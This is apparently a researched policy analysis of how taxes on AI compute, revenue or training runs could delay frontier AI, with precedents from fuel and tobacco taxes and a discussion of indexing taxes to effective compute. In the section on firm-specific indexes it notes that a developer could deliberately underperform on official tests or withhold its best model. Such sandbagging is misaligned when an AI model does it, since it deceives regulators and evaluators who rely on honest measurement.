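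A percentage tax on AI revenue also slows a developer by reducing how much compute it can buy. If a 10% tax came entirely out of the developer's income and the developer cut its training budget in proportion, it could buy 10% less compute, a delay of about two weeks. Falling prices don't erode this tax, but a developer that trains with investors' money pays little until it has customers. Tax authorities know how to audit revenue, but when a company sells AI as part of a larger product, they would have trouble deciding how much of the revenue comes from AI. Companies would therefore have a reason to bundle AI with other products.

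### Higher rates for larger training runs

Mowshowitz preferred a tax on training runs that rises more than proportionally with model size, compute and data. He considered large-scale training the most dangerous activity and wanted to steer companies towards smaller models.

He did not specify rates, but a simple schedule shows how such a tax would work. Suppose the rate is proportional to the number of FLOP in a run, so that doubling the size of a run quadruples the tax, and that the largest run a developer can afford on the first day is taxed at 100%. As budgets grow and chips improve, the developer moves into higher rates. Its physical compute eventually grows by a factor of about 2.2 a year instead of 5, and its effective compute by about 6.7 instead of 15.

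The next table compares this schedule with the simpler taxes. Every tax starts at 100% of the price of compute, with a delay of 3.1 months. The fixed sums rise with inflation, and chip prices rise at the rate seen between the P100 and the GB300.

| Tax | Rate after five years | Delay after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum per chip | 39% | 1.5 months |
| Percentage of the price | 100% | 3.1 months |
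| Fixed sum per kilowatt-hour | 137% | 3.8 months |
| Fixed sum per FLOP | 734% | 9.4 months |
| Rate proportional to the size of the run | about 7,900% | 19 months |

At a rate of 7,900%, a developer would pay $79 in tax for every dollar of compute. Few investors would keep increasing their funding on those terms, so the fixed-budget calculation probably understates the delay if the tax covers everyone. It overstates the delay if developers can train elsewhere.

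Better algorithms erode this tax especially fast for a developer that only wants to match what existing models can do. If training such a model takes a third as many FLOP a year later, the developer pays a third of the rate on a third as much compute, so its tax bill falls to a ninth even before chips become cheaper. Such developers would soon pay almost nothing, while companies at the frontier would pay more every year.

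Large training runs are easier to detect than everyday use of a model. If a run goes undetected, Mowshowitz suggests that the authorities can still ask whether anyone paid the tax on a model's training once a company is using it. But officials would have to define a single run, because a developer could split its training into several smaller ones. It could also put more compute into post-training or let a model reason for longer when it answers. Mowshowitz expects the ways people avoid such a tax to be safer than what it discourages. This is plausible if they train smaller models, but less so if they reach the same ability through better algorithms.

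### The gasoline tax as a precedent

The US federal gasoline tax is a fixed tax on an input. Congress set it at 18.4 cents a gallon in 1993 and has not changed it since. The Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Federal Gas Tax* (2026) puts its loss of purchasing power at about 74% between fiscal years 1993 and 2025, measured against the prices governments pay for investment such as roads.

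That figure measures what the revenue can buy. The Eno Center for Transportation's *The Gas Tax Versus Inflation* distinguishes this from what motorists feel, which depends on consumer prices. After adjusting for general inflation, the tax was worth 45% less in 2021 than in 1993, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *It’s Been 28 Years Since We Last Raised the Gas Tax*. For a tax meant to change behaviour, the relevant measure is the one based on consumer prices.

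The price of gasoline has tripled since 1993, according to Michigan Public's *Trump wants a gas tax holiday. There's a much bigger problem looming* (2026), so the gasoline tax is now a much smaller share of the price. The Congressional Research Service put that share at about 4% in May 2026. A fixed tax per FLOP would instead become a larger share of the price, because the price of a FLOP falls.

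Better fuel economy erodes the gasoline tax as algorithmic efficiency would erode a compute tax. Consumer Reports' *Funding the Road Ahead* (2026) calculates that the gasoline tax has lost 81% of its purchasing power since 1993. It attributes this to compounding reductions of 77% from higher road costs, 15% from better fuel economy and 2% from electric vehicles. The average car went from 19.6 miles per gallon in 1995 to 23.0 in 2025, so the tax per mile fell 15%, from 0.94 cents to 0.80 cents, before inflation. Algorithms that improve threefold a year reduce the compute needed by the same percentage in less than two months.

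Fuel economy also depends partly on policy, whereas nobody has a comparable way to slow algorithmic progress. Transportation for America (2026) reports that after the Trump administration changed vehicle policy, the Congressional Budget Office projected that highway tax revenue would rise from $44.2 billion in 2025 to nearly $52 billion in 2035, because Americans would drive more and buy more fuel.

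The gasoline tax is at least easy to collect. Drivers pay it at the pump, but the government collects it from about 850 refiners, distributors and other suppliers. A tax on AI chips could work similarly, with even fewer companies to monitor.

A tax set as a fixed sum also tends to stay unchanged. Congress has never suspended the gasoline tax, although members have often proposed it, most recently when the war with Iran pushed prices up by more than $1.50 a gallon in 2026. Roll Call's *Gas tax holiday bill on ice despite House rule fracas* (2026) describes a failed attempt in September to force a House vote. This inertia has made the gasoline tax lighter, but it would let the rate of a tax per FLOP climb from 100% to over 700% in five years unless Congress intervened.

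Some states have tried to stop fuel economy from eroding their revenue by charging drivers for each mile. This taxes travel, the output, instead of fuel, the input, so a more efficient engine no longer reduces the tax. Inflation still reduces its real value, and Consumer Reports recommends indexing the charge. Most of the programmes it describes are voluntary pilots. Drivers either report their odometer reading once a year or let a device in the car record the distance. The odometer can't show which miles a car travelled in another state. A GPS device can, but it costs more to run and records where people go.

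A flat charge per mile also removes the fuel tax's incentive to buy an efficient car, and it undercharges heavy vehicles, which do more damage to roads. For AI, the equivalent of a mile would be a model's ability, which is much harder to measure than distance.

Governments have more often settled for a flat fee on electric vehicles, which use no gasoline. Consumer Reports counts 41 states with an annual fee. A House bill would add a federal fee of $130, rising to $150, according to Scripps News' *Congress considers new $130 annual fee for electric vehicles*. But Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* says Congress is highly unlikely to pass a highway bill before the current law expires on 11 December. Like a levy per chip, the fee is simple to collect, but someone who drives 3,000 miles a year pays as much as someone who drives 30,000.

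## The tax rates governments have reached and how fast they raised them

A worldwide tax on AI compute would have to be about 1,400% to delay the frontier by a year, if buyers paid all of it and kept their total spending unchanged. The highest rate any government has reached so far is 25%, which applies to a few types of chip and exempts American data centres.

Governments quote taxes in different ways, so comparing them requires a common scale. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends that taxes make up at least 75% of the retail price of cigarettes, which includes the tax. At 75%, a $10 pack contains $7.50 of tax and $2.50 for the maker and the shop, so the tax is 300% of the pre-tax price. Similarly, a seller that hands over 15% of its revenue keeps 85 cents of each dollar, so the tax is 15 ÷ 85, or about 18%, of the pre-tax price.

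The table again uses the central assumptions that the cost of effective compute falls 4.47-fold a year and effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold. It also treats every levy as covering all the compute frontier developers buy and being fully passed through to the price. The actual AI levies cover much less, so their effects are smaller than the table shows.

| Levy | Status | Rate on the pre-tax price | Time to offset | Delay |
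|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from certain chips sold in China | Agreed in 2025 | 18% | 1.3 months | 3 weeks |
| US tariff on certain advanced chips | In force since January 2026; US data centres exempt | 25% | 1.8 months | 1 month |
| Virginia's tax on data-centre electricity | July 2026 to June 2028 | 0.7% of the cost of compute | 2 days | 1 day |
| European digital services taxes | In force, but not aimed at compute | 2–5% | 5–12 days | 3–7 days |
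| Casar's token and revenue tax | Bill | 2–3% at first | 5–7 days | 3–4 days |
| Wyden's tax on data-centre receipts | Draft, rate undecided | 3%, for illustration | 1 week | 4 days |
| Gallego's tax on data-centre receipts | Policy paper | 11% | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Highest carbon taxes, on petrol | In force | about 50% | 3.2 months | 1.8 months |
| British petrol, duty and value-added tax | In force | about 120% | 6.3 months | 3.5 months |
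| WHO benchmark for tobacco | Met by about 40 countries | 300% | 11 months | 6 months |
| British petrol in 1999 | Historical peak | over 400% | 13 months | 7 months |

### The levies on chips

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, in return for export licences. Kritik Bakış's *The Case for Taxing AI* (2025) describes the fee as technically an export control, but says it shows how a tax on AI inputs could work. The fee would be a poor model for slowing frontier AI development, because it covered only weakened chips made for the Chinese market and did not tax any American developer's computing.

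The 25% tariff began on 15 January 2026. Thomson Reuters' *Trump administration imposes tariffs on advanced AI chips under Section 232 authority* (2026) lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X among the taxed chips. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, repairs and startups, so the tariff applies mainly to chips that are imported and then re-exported. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) notes that the tariff came one day after the government eased the rules for exporting such chips to China, and that it appears to have been a condition of those sales. Both chip levies therefore raise the price of compute for foreign buyers, and may leave a few more chips for American buyers.

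The tariff's exemption matters far more than its 25% rate. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that importers brought $143.2 billion of computer processing units into the United States in the first half of 2026 and paid little or no tariff on them. At 25%, they would have owed about $36 billion.

The government could still remove the exemption. A review that might have done so was due on 1 July, but Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, found it still unpublished by late August. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wants a broad chip tariff, though Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that he would exempt companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States. On 26 November, Taiwan's economics ministry said that Washington had not yet put forward the wider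 tariff, according to UDN's *美232半導體關稅* (2026). Separate tariffs that the administration proposed that week also exclude chips and servers, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*.

### Electricity, receipts and tokens

Virginia has gone furthest in taxing data centres directly. Its rate is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Wingfield (2026), *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*. Using the earlier figures for an H100, the tax adds about 14% to the cost of electricity but only about 1.5 cents, or 0.7%, to an hourly rent of $2.35.

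The law also caps collections at $600 million a year, which data centres would reach at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours. Above that, the average tax per kilowatt-hour falls as they use more electricity. Virginia's Senate had first proposed a fee of $35 to $45 per kilowatt on the capacity of data centres' diesel generators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026).

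The closest thing to a compute tax in Congress is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Casar introduced with two other Democrats on 6 August. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. These rates would apply while unemployment is 5% or less and increase as it rises above that level. If AI abilities advanced quickly without eliminating many jobs, the tax would stay at its minimum.

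Wyden's plan would tax the gross receipts of data-centre operators, meaning their income before expenses. The white paper that launched it, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), says the plan will have a "low single-digit rate" and will not end data-centre development. The draft bill leaves the rate blank but makes it higher for data centres that serve the largest cloud companies, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). Mayer Brown adds that Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed 10%.

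The white paper offers a way to tax companies that use their own chips and so never sell the computing. The staff would estimate a company's minimum receipts by adding a standard profit margin to the cost of its equipment, rent, wages and electricity, and would tax that amount if it exceeded the actual receipts. A compute tax at a higher rate could use the same method.

Other proposals are harder to convert to a percentage rate. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens on commercial AI services, Digital Today reports. A 50-cent tax would be 5% on a model that costs $10 per million tokens and 50% on one that costs $1. Senator Bernie Sanders would make AI companies with more than $200 million in AI receipts hand over shares equal to half their ownership, according to The Trusted Professional's *Sanders Proposes AI Equity Tax to Fund Payments for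 Americans*. A one-time transfer wouldn't change the price of chips bought afterward, but investors who feared a second transfer might invest less.

Digital services taxes are mostly European. The United Kingdom set its rate at 2% in 2020, while France chose 3% and Austria 5%. These taxes apply to revenue from activities such as online advertising, search engines and marketplaces, so a developer that sells subscriptions to an AI model may owe nothing.

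*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) collects these ideas and many others for local, state and federal governments. None of the 34 is a tax on training runs or FLOP.

### Whether the net rate is below zero

Governments debating new taxes also exempt data centres from existing ones. Virginia kept its sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment when it introduced the electricity tax. The sales tax in Northern Virginia is 6%, so the exemption saves the buyer of a $26,000 H100 about $1,560. The electricity tax adds about $135 a year to the cost of running the same chip, or $270 over the two years the tax is due to last. Bloomberg Law puts the statewide value of the exemption at nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, more than three times the maximum the new tax can raise in a year.

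The main federal tax break is 100% bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment from its taxable profit in the first year instead of spreading it over several. The total deduction is the same, but the company gets it sooner. At the 21% corporate tax rate, and assuming the company could earn 8% a year on the money, getting the deduction sooner is worth about 2.6% of a chip's price.

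Senator Mark Warner has introduced a bill that would postpone tax deductions for AI data centres. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026), in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, estimate that the bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. Most of that would come before 2031, and from 2034 the bill would reduce revenue each year because companies would be taking the postponed deductions.

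Together, the two breaks make a chip in Northern Virginia about 8% cheaper than it would be under ordinary sales tax and depreciation. The net tax rate is negative relative to what a buyer without the breaks would pay, even after adding the electricity tax. It is close to zero relative to no tax at all, because neither break pays anyone to buy chips.

Some economists would reject the second comparison. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* argues, with good reason, that immediate deduction is neutral treatment, open to any business, and not a subsidy. If the government bears the same share of an investment's cost as it later takes of the return, the tax leaves a project that only just breaks even no worse off. But if the company borrows the money and also deducts the interest, the tax on such a project can fall below zero. The sales-tax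 exemption more clearly favours one industry, although the principle of not taxing business inputs would support extending it to all businesses.

Ramzanali cites a much larger figure, $75 billion in federal tax breaks for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia in 2025. That figure covers all their federal tax breaks, not only those for computing equipment, so it can't be converted into a tax rate on compute. He also points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. An early deduction does little for a company that owes no tax, but the company may benefit indirectly if its cloud provider passes on some of the saving.

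Tax breaks for data centres are becoming less secure. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* reports that Maine has repealed its sales-tax incentive and that Ohio, Illinois and Arizona have suspended theirs. A bill from Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, would tax data centres an amount equal to any state or local incentive they receive, cancelling the benefit. Ending both the sales-tax exemption and bonus depreciation everywhere would raise chip prices by almost 9% at most, which would delay the frontier by only about 11 days.

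### The heaviest taxes on other goods

Tobacco taxes show how high a tax can go when a government wants people to buy less of something. A 300% tax on compute would keep the price of effective compute above its pre-tax level for 11 months and delay the AI frontier by six months.

Motor fuel is a closer comparison because businesses need it as an input. Britain set fuel duty at 52.95 pence a litre in 2022. At a pump price of £1.40 a litre, duty and value-added tax together come to about 76 pence on fuel worth 64 pence, a rate of roughly 120%. In 1999 the two taxes made up over 80% of the price of unleaded petrol, a rate above 400%, partly because crude oil was cheap.

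Carbon taxes are lower than commonly thought. The highest, in countries such as Uruguay and Sweden, are about $150 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms, so the tax is around 35 cents per litre, or half of a pre-tax price of 70 cents.

None of these tax levels would delay frontier AI by a year through higher prices alone. Only the British petrol tax of 1999 would keep the price of effective compute above its starting level for more than a year, and it would do so for about 13 months. If expensive compute also slows research, and laboratories can't replace experiments with researchers, as assumed earlier, a tobacco-level tax would cause a delay of about 11 months and the 1999 petrol tax a delay of slightly more than a year. None of the AI levies in the table reaches two months on any of these measures.

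### How fast governments have raised taxes

How fast a tax rises matters more than its level, because it would have to make compute about 4.5 times as expensive each year to hold the price of effective compute steady. Several governments have written yearly increases, known as escalators, into their tax plans.

The best-known example is British fuel duty. In March 1993 the Conservative government committed to raising the duty by at least 3% a year above inflation. It raised the annual increase to 5% that November, and the incoming Labour government made it 6% in 1997. The duty on unleaded petrol doubled in six years, from about 23 pence a litre to 47. Hauliers protested, oil prices began to climb, and in November 1999 the chancellor, Gordon Brown, gave up the automatic increases. The following September farmers and lorry drivers blockaded refineries and fuel depots until many filling stations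 ran dry, and the next budget cut the duty. Governments froze it for most of the years that followed, and it has not gone above its 2011 level, even in cash terms.

Australia raised tobacco duty faster and for longer. From December 2013 to September 2020 it made eight increases of 12.5% on top of the regular adjustment for wages, which together multiplied the duty by about 2.6 before counting wage growth. A Labor government began the series and its conservative successor extended it. The increases stopped because the schedule ran out, not because of a revolt, and in 2023 a new Labor government added three more of 5% each. By then a large illegal market had grown up, and gangs were fire-bombing shops to control it. Revenue fell from about A$16 billion in 2019–20 to less than half that within five years. Smoking had declined too, but many smokers were buying on the black market and not paying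 the duty.

Canada's consumer carbon charge had the fastest-rising rate. It began in 2019 at C$20 per tonne, in provinces without a system of their own, and rose every April to reach C$80 in 2024, with C$170 planned for 2030. The rate quadrupled in five years, but it started so low that the price of fuel rose much more slowly. The charge on a litre of petrol went from 4.4 cents to 17.6 cents, so the taxed price of petrol that would otherwise cost C$1.40 rose by less than 2% a year.

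The government paid most of the money back to households, but the charge became one of the least popular policies in the country. The Conservative opposition promised to abolish it. Mark Carney, the new Liberal prime minister, set it to zero from 1 April 2025, weeks before an election that he won.

The next table shows the most each escalator could raise the taxed price in a year, excluding inflation or wage growth, and how much delay the same price increase would add if a government applied it to compute.

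| Escalator | Years | What ended it | Largest yearly rise in the taxed price | Delay added each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British fuel duty, 3% to 6% above inflation | 1993–1999 | Protests and rising oil prices | 6% | 8 days |
| Australian tobacco duty, 12.5% above wage growth | 2013–2020 | The schedule ran out | 12.5% | 16 days |
| Canadian carbon charge on petrol, C$10 to C$15 per tonne | 2019–2025 | A change of prime minister before an election | about 2% | 3 days |
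| Increase needed to keep the price of effective compute steady | – | – | about 350% | 6.5 months |

All eight Australian increases together would add about four months of delay. None of the escalators, applied as a percentage of the compute price, would cause more than a year of delay within a decade.

An escalator has more effect when added to a tax of a fixed sum per FLOP, which already becomes heavier as chips improve. Such a tax, starting at 100% and rising only with inflation, would reach a one-year delay in its seventh year. With Australia's annual 12.5% increase added, it would reach that delay shortly after the fifth year, when the rate would be over 1,300%. In the comparison, only this combination of real political speeds and plausible tax design causes a delay of more than a year, and legislators would have to leave the schedule unchanged for about as long as Canada's lasted.

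### Why AI could be different

Millions of drivers, smokers and households pay the taxes described above, but a compute tax would have few payers. The Senate white paper suggests applying its strictest rules to operators with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets and to data centres that mainly serve customers who spend at least $2 billion a year on such services. Only a handful of companies are that large. Canada's experience offers some evidence that a tax with few payers is easier to keep. When Carney removed the consumer charge, he kept the carbon price for large industrial emitters, which most voters never see. But that price also met resistance, and Alberta froze its own version at C$95 within weeks.

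Public opinion is also the opposite of what it was in Britain in 2000 or Canada in 2025. In a CBS midterm exit poll cited by Mayer Brown, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) reports that the side that wanted limits won 52 of 53 local votes on data-centre development. Some people in the industry accept a tax in principle. Osmonbekov reports that Dario Amodei has suggested 3% of the revenue from using models, and that Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would pay 10% on tokens.

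The Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Wyden will chair the Senate committee that writes tax law. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass major tax legislation with a simple majority, while most other AI bills would need more votes in the Senate. A president can still veto a tax, and Donald Trump wants more data centres. In November he threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build them abroad, according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. Trump wanted the data centres built at home, but such a penalty might also make a domestic compute tax harder to escape if a later government introduced one.

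Voters angry about data centres are objecting to electricity bills, water use and the loss of jobs. The resulting taxes are meant to pay for those harms, so their sponsors need the industry to keep growing. A tax that falls on few companies can also meet strong resistance. Lautz and colleagues calculate that a 4% tax on gross receipts could take 40% of an operator's profit, or 200% if its margin were thin enough. Adding 4% to the price of compute would delay frontier training by about five days. Companies would therefore fight hard against a tax even if it barely slowed training.

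Chip sellers with high profits could pay a tax out of their margins, but this would not slow developers until supply adjusts.

Governments sometimes raise taxes very quickly by executive order. Trump raised the additional tariffs on Chinese goods from 20% at the start of April 2025 to 145% by April 10, which doubled the price importers paid for a Chinese product. No tax with scheduled increases has risen nearly that fast. The full rate lasted only about a month, and within days the administration had exempted computers, servers and chips from most of it.

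## Whether a tax can be indexed to effective compute

Better chips don't reduce the tax a developer owes under a fixed tax per FLOP, but better algorithms do, because they reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given ability. A government could try to offset this by multiplying the tax per FLOP each year by the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency, which would in effect tax effective compute. If a given ability takes a third as many FLOP as it did a year earlier, the tax on each FLOP triples, and a developer owes the same tax for that ability as before.

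### What the index has to get right

As before, c is the starting price of a FLOP, s the starting tax, h the yearly improvement in chips and a the yearly gain from algorithms. After n years the indexed tax is s × a^n per FLOP, but each FLOP also does the work of a^n base-year FLOP. A unit of effective compute therefore costs:

c / (h × a)^n + s

Progress shrinks only the first term. Suppose s equals c, chips improve by 49% a year and algorithms improve threefold a year. The price then starts at twice c, falls to 1.22 times c after a year and levels off just above c, so effective compute never gets cheaper than it was before the tax began. After three years, the tax would be about 8,900% of the price of computing. With fixed budgets, the frontier would be 20 months behind, compared with 6.5 months under the same tax without an index.

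All of this depends on the official estimate of a. Take an ability that costs $100 million in compute and $100 million in tax at the start. If the true gain is threefold a year, the compute costs only about $1.1 million after three years, but the tax depends on what the index says:

| Official yearly gain | Tax for the same ability after three years | Error | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No index | $3.7 million | 27 times too low | 6.5 months |
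| 2× | $30 million | 3.4 times too low | 15 months |
| 3× | $100 million | none | 20 months |
| 6× | $800 million | 8 times too high | 29 months |

The delay depends on the logarithm of the price, so it varies much less than the tax. But the calculation again assumes fixed budgets, and nobody would willingly pay $800 million in tax on $1.1 million of computing.

A constant error in the yearly estimate compounds. If the true gain is 3× a year, after five years the 2× index would be 7.6 times too low and the 6× index 32 times too high. To keep the tax within a factor of two of the right level for three years, officials would have to estimate the yearly gain to within a factor of about 1.26, or between 2.4× and 3.8×. The central range for frontier training, 3× to 6×, is wider than that.

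### Choosing a benchmark and a base

Officials would first have to decide which kind of performance the index should track. Mertens and colleagues measured a shared algorithmic gain of 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, but 11-fold on a set of hard mathematics problems. If both trends continued for three years, an index based on mathematics would be about twice as high as one based on broad knowledge.

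Combining many benchmarks makes the index less dependent on any single one, but officials still have to weight them. On the 38-benchmark scale of Ho and colleagues, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its influence on the result. The mix of benchmarks also affects companies differently, which would give them reason to lobby over it. For example, Anthropic's Claude models score better than the combined scale predicts on a software engineering benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

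Officials also need a baseline to compare new methods with, and the measured gain in efficiency depends on which one they choose. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of "mixture of experts" models, in which only part of the network works on each word. Developers train each model with more compute than the last. The models become 63% more efficient each year when compared with the LSTM, the older network design. But they are twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at every size, so their yearly gain by that comparison is zero.

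Both measurements are correct. After three years, the first would have raised the tax more than fourfold, while the second would have left it unchanged. The Transformer is the more sensible base, since no frontier developer would otherwise train an LSTM. More generally, officials should compare each year's methods with the previous year's and multiply the yearly gains together. This keeps the comparison relevant but carries each year's error into every later tax bill.

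### Gains that depend on scale

The 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated applies only at the scale of 2023's frontier models. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same years was perhaps 20-fold. An index based on frontier models would therefore charge small developers for gains they never had. Exempting small training runs would solve most of this problem, and a tax aimed at the frontier would probably exempt them anyway.

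A harder problem is that the tax would change the quantity the index measures. Once the tax makes up nearly the whole price of a FLOP, a developer's compute grows only as fast as its budget divided by the index. If budgets grow 3.5-fold a year and the index threefold, compute grows by less than 20% a year instead of fivefold. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if efficiency gains come mainly from scale, limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

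If algorithms almost stopped improving, an accurate index would level off, but one that extrapolated the old trend would keep tripling the tax. To keep the index accurate, officials would need new measurements every year, and these would have to come from large models, which few developers train.

### Differences between developers and models

The regression of Mertens and colleagues is close to what a statistical office might use, but the shared gain it estimates depends heavily on which models are in the sample. Dividing the published coefficient for the last period by the one for compute, and raising ten to that power, gives the following gains between the first period (late 2022 to autumn 2023) and the last (mid-2024 to early 2025):

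| Sample | Models | Shared gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 7.5× |
| Major developers | 122 | 2.2× |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.7× |
| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 51× |

The figures for major developers are imprecise, and two of the three aren't statistically distinguishable from no gain. But a tax on frontier training would naturally use the figure in the last row, which is estimated from 61 models and is almost seven times the figure for the whole sample.

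Measuring each developer separately would be even harder. OpenAI's models appear to be about 10 times as efficient as those of small developers, but the standard error is large enough that the true ratio could be anywhere from a fifth to several hundred. Efficiency also varies widely among models from the same company, with a 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles that grows to 186-fold on mathematics. A factor of 41 is more than three years of progress at threefold a year, so a company's measured efficiency could depend mostly on which of its models officials tested.

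Developers' secrecy is a smaller obstacle than it seems. Mertens and colleagues had to use outside estimates of the compute behind many closed models, whereas a tax authority would already require developers to report their FLOP. The authority would need to know only how much compute went into a model and how well the model performs, not how any new method works. But it would need access to unreleased models, since a developer could keep its most efficient one for internal use.

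### Compute outside the main training run

Most efficiency estimates leave out the gains from post-training, which can be large. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, or about two years of progress at threefold a year. An index that left out this gain could understate effective compute by up to a factor of ten.

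Part of a reasoning model's higher score comes from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and part from the extra compute the model uses to answer each question. If the tax applies only to training, an index based on scores would wrongly count gains from longer answers as improvements in training and raise the tax on every training FLOP. Officials could avoid this by giving every model the same compute per answer during the test. But they would have to choose the amount, and some models make better use of a large allowance than others.

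Distillation distorts the index in a similar way, because the small model's compute total leaves out the compute used to train the large model. Ho and colleagues drop distilled models for this reason. A tax authority could do the same, or add a share of the large model's compute to the total for each model that learned from it. Dropping them seems better for a frontier index, although the index would understate how quickly followers catch up. If the compute followers need to match an existing ability falls 16-fold a year while the index rises threefold, the tax on that ability still falls by a factor of about five each year.

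### One index for the industry or one for each developer

Every developer pays the same tax per FLOP under an industry-wide index, while under a firm-specific index the rate depends on the developer's own efficiency. Only a firm-specific index truly makes the tax one on effective compute, but it would remove much of the reward for inventing better algorithms.

The ability in the earlier example costs $1.1 million in compute and $100 million in tax after three years. If a developer then invents a method that halves the FLOP required, it saves half of both amounts, or about $50 million, under an industry-wide index that hasn't yet moved. Under a firm-specific index, its tax per FLOP doubles, so it still owes $100 million in tax and saves only about half a million dollars on compute.

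Developers would put less effort into efficiency, which a government that wants to slow AI may see as an advantage. But they would also have good reason to hide the efficiency they achieve. A developer could deliberately do badly on the official tests, withhold its best model or move its research to a new subsidiary with no record. It could also concentrate on improvements the index leaves out, such as better use of compute after training. The tax would also reward waste, because an inefficient developer would pay less per FLOP than an efficient one.

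An industry-wide index is harder to manipulate because each developer has only a small influence on it. But it favours the developer that is ahead. If the index is a geometric average over five developers and one of them doubles its efficiency, the tax per FLOP rises by 15% for all five. If each previously owed $100 million to train a model of a given ability, the developer that improved would now owe $57 million and its rivals $115 million. Heim and Pilz note that proprietary advances can widen a leader's advantage even without a tax, and this index would widen it further.

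The industry-wide version would slow the industry as a whole but leave a secretive leading company partly exempt. It is still the better choice, mainly because officials couldn't measure each company's efficiency well enough to defend the resulting tax bills in court.

### How AI developers have used effective compute

Two developers have used effective compute in their safety rules to decide when to test a model for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. It defined the term as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements in training techniques.

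The policy proposed to measure effective compute by tracking how a model's abilities scale, for example through its error on a set of test text. In principle, a developer trains several models of different sizes with an old method and draws a curve of error against compute. The point where the curve matches the new model's error gives the compute the old method would have needed.

This is a sound way to measure improvements in pre-training, but it doesn't capture everything that fine-tuning and better tools add. Anthropic therefore also scheduled tests every three months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold rule but tied it to automated tests in areas relevant to catastrophic risk, and set the calendar interval at six months. The company says it counts improvements made after pre-training in calendar time because it does "not yet have a metric" for them. An outside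 tax authority would be trying to measure something that a leading developer could not, even with full access to its own models and records.

The two intervals also nearly coincide. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, a fourfold increase takes about six months, so a six-month schedule would have much the same effect as the index as long as the trend holds.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses effective compute to explain a different threshold. One sign that AI has dramatically sped up AI research is that abilities improve as much in one year as they previously would have in two. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would then mean roughly an 81-fold increase in a year. The threshold itself is based on overall abilities, and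 the company judges when it has been reached.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a lower trigger. The company would test its models whenever effective compute more than doubled or a "major algorithmic breakthrough" occurred. The framework didn't define effective compute or give a method for measuring it. The second condition suggests some uncertainty about the first, since effective compute should already include the gains from a breakthrough. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which describes the 2025 revision, emphasizes "scalable evaluations" of what models can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for models covered by European law, adds that the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds.

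Errors in measuring effective compute matter less when the measure triggers tests than when it sets a tax. If a developer misjudges a fourfold increase by half, it runs its tests a few months early or late and then starts counting again from the new model. Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold safety margin to allow for the gap between tests. A tax index has no such margin, and any error in it makes developers pay too much or too little tax.

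### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have faced a simpler version of this problem when deciding which models to regulate. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can amend this threshold to reflect developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It kept the threshold in its July 2025 guidelines and appears not to have changed it since.

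California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The state's Department of Technology must review the definition every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The threshold appears unchanged.

The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP shows how much an index could move. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. If algorithms have since improved threefold a year, 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute now takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP of actual compute, or about 1.5 × 10²³ if they have improved sixfold a year. To keep covering the same level of ability, the Commission would have had to lower the threshold by a factor of 13 to 65.

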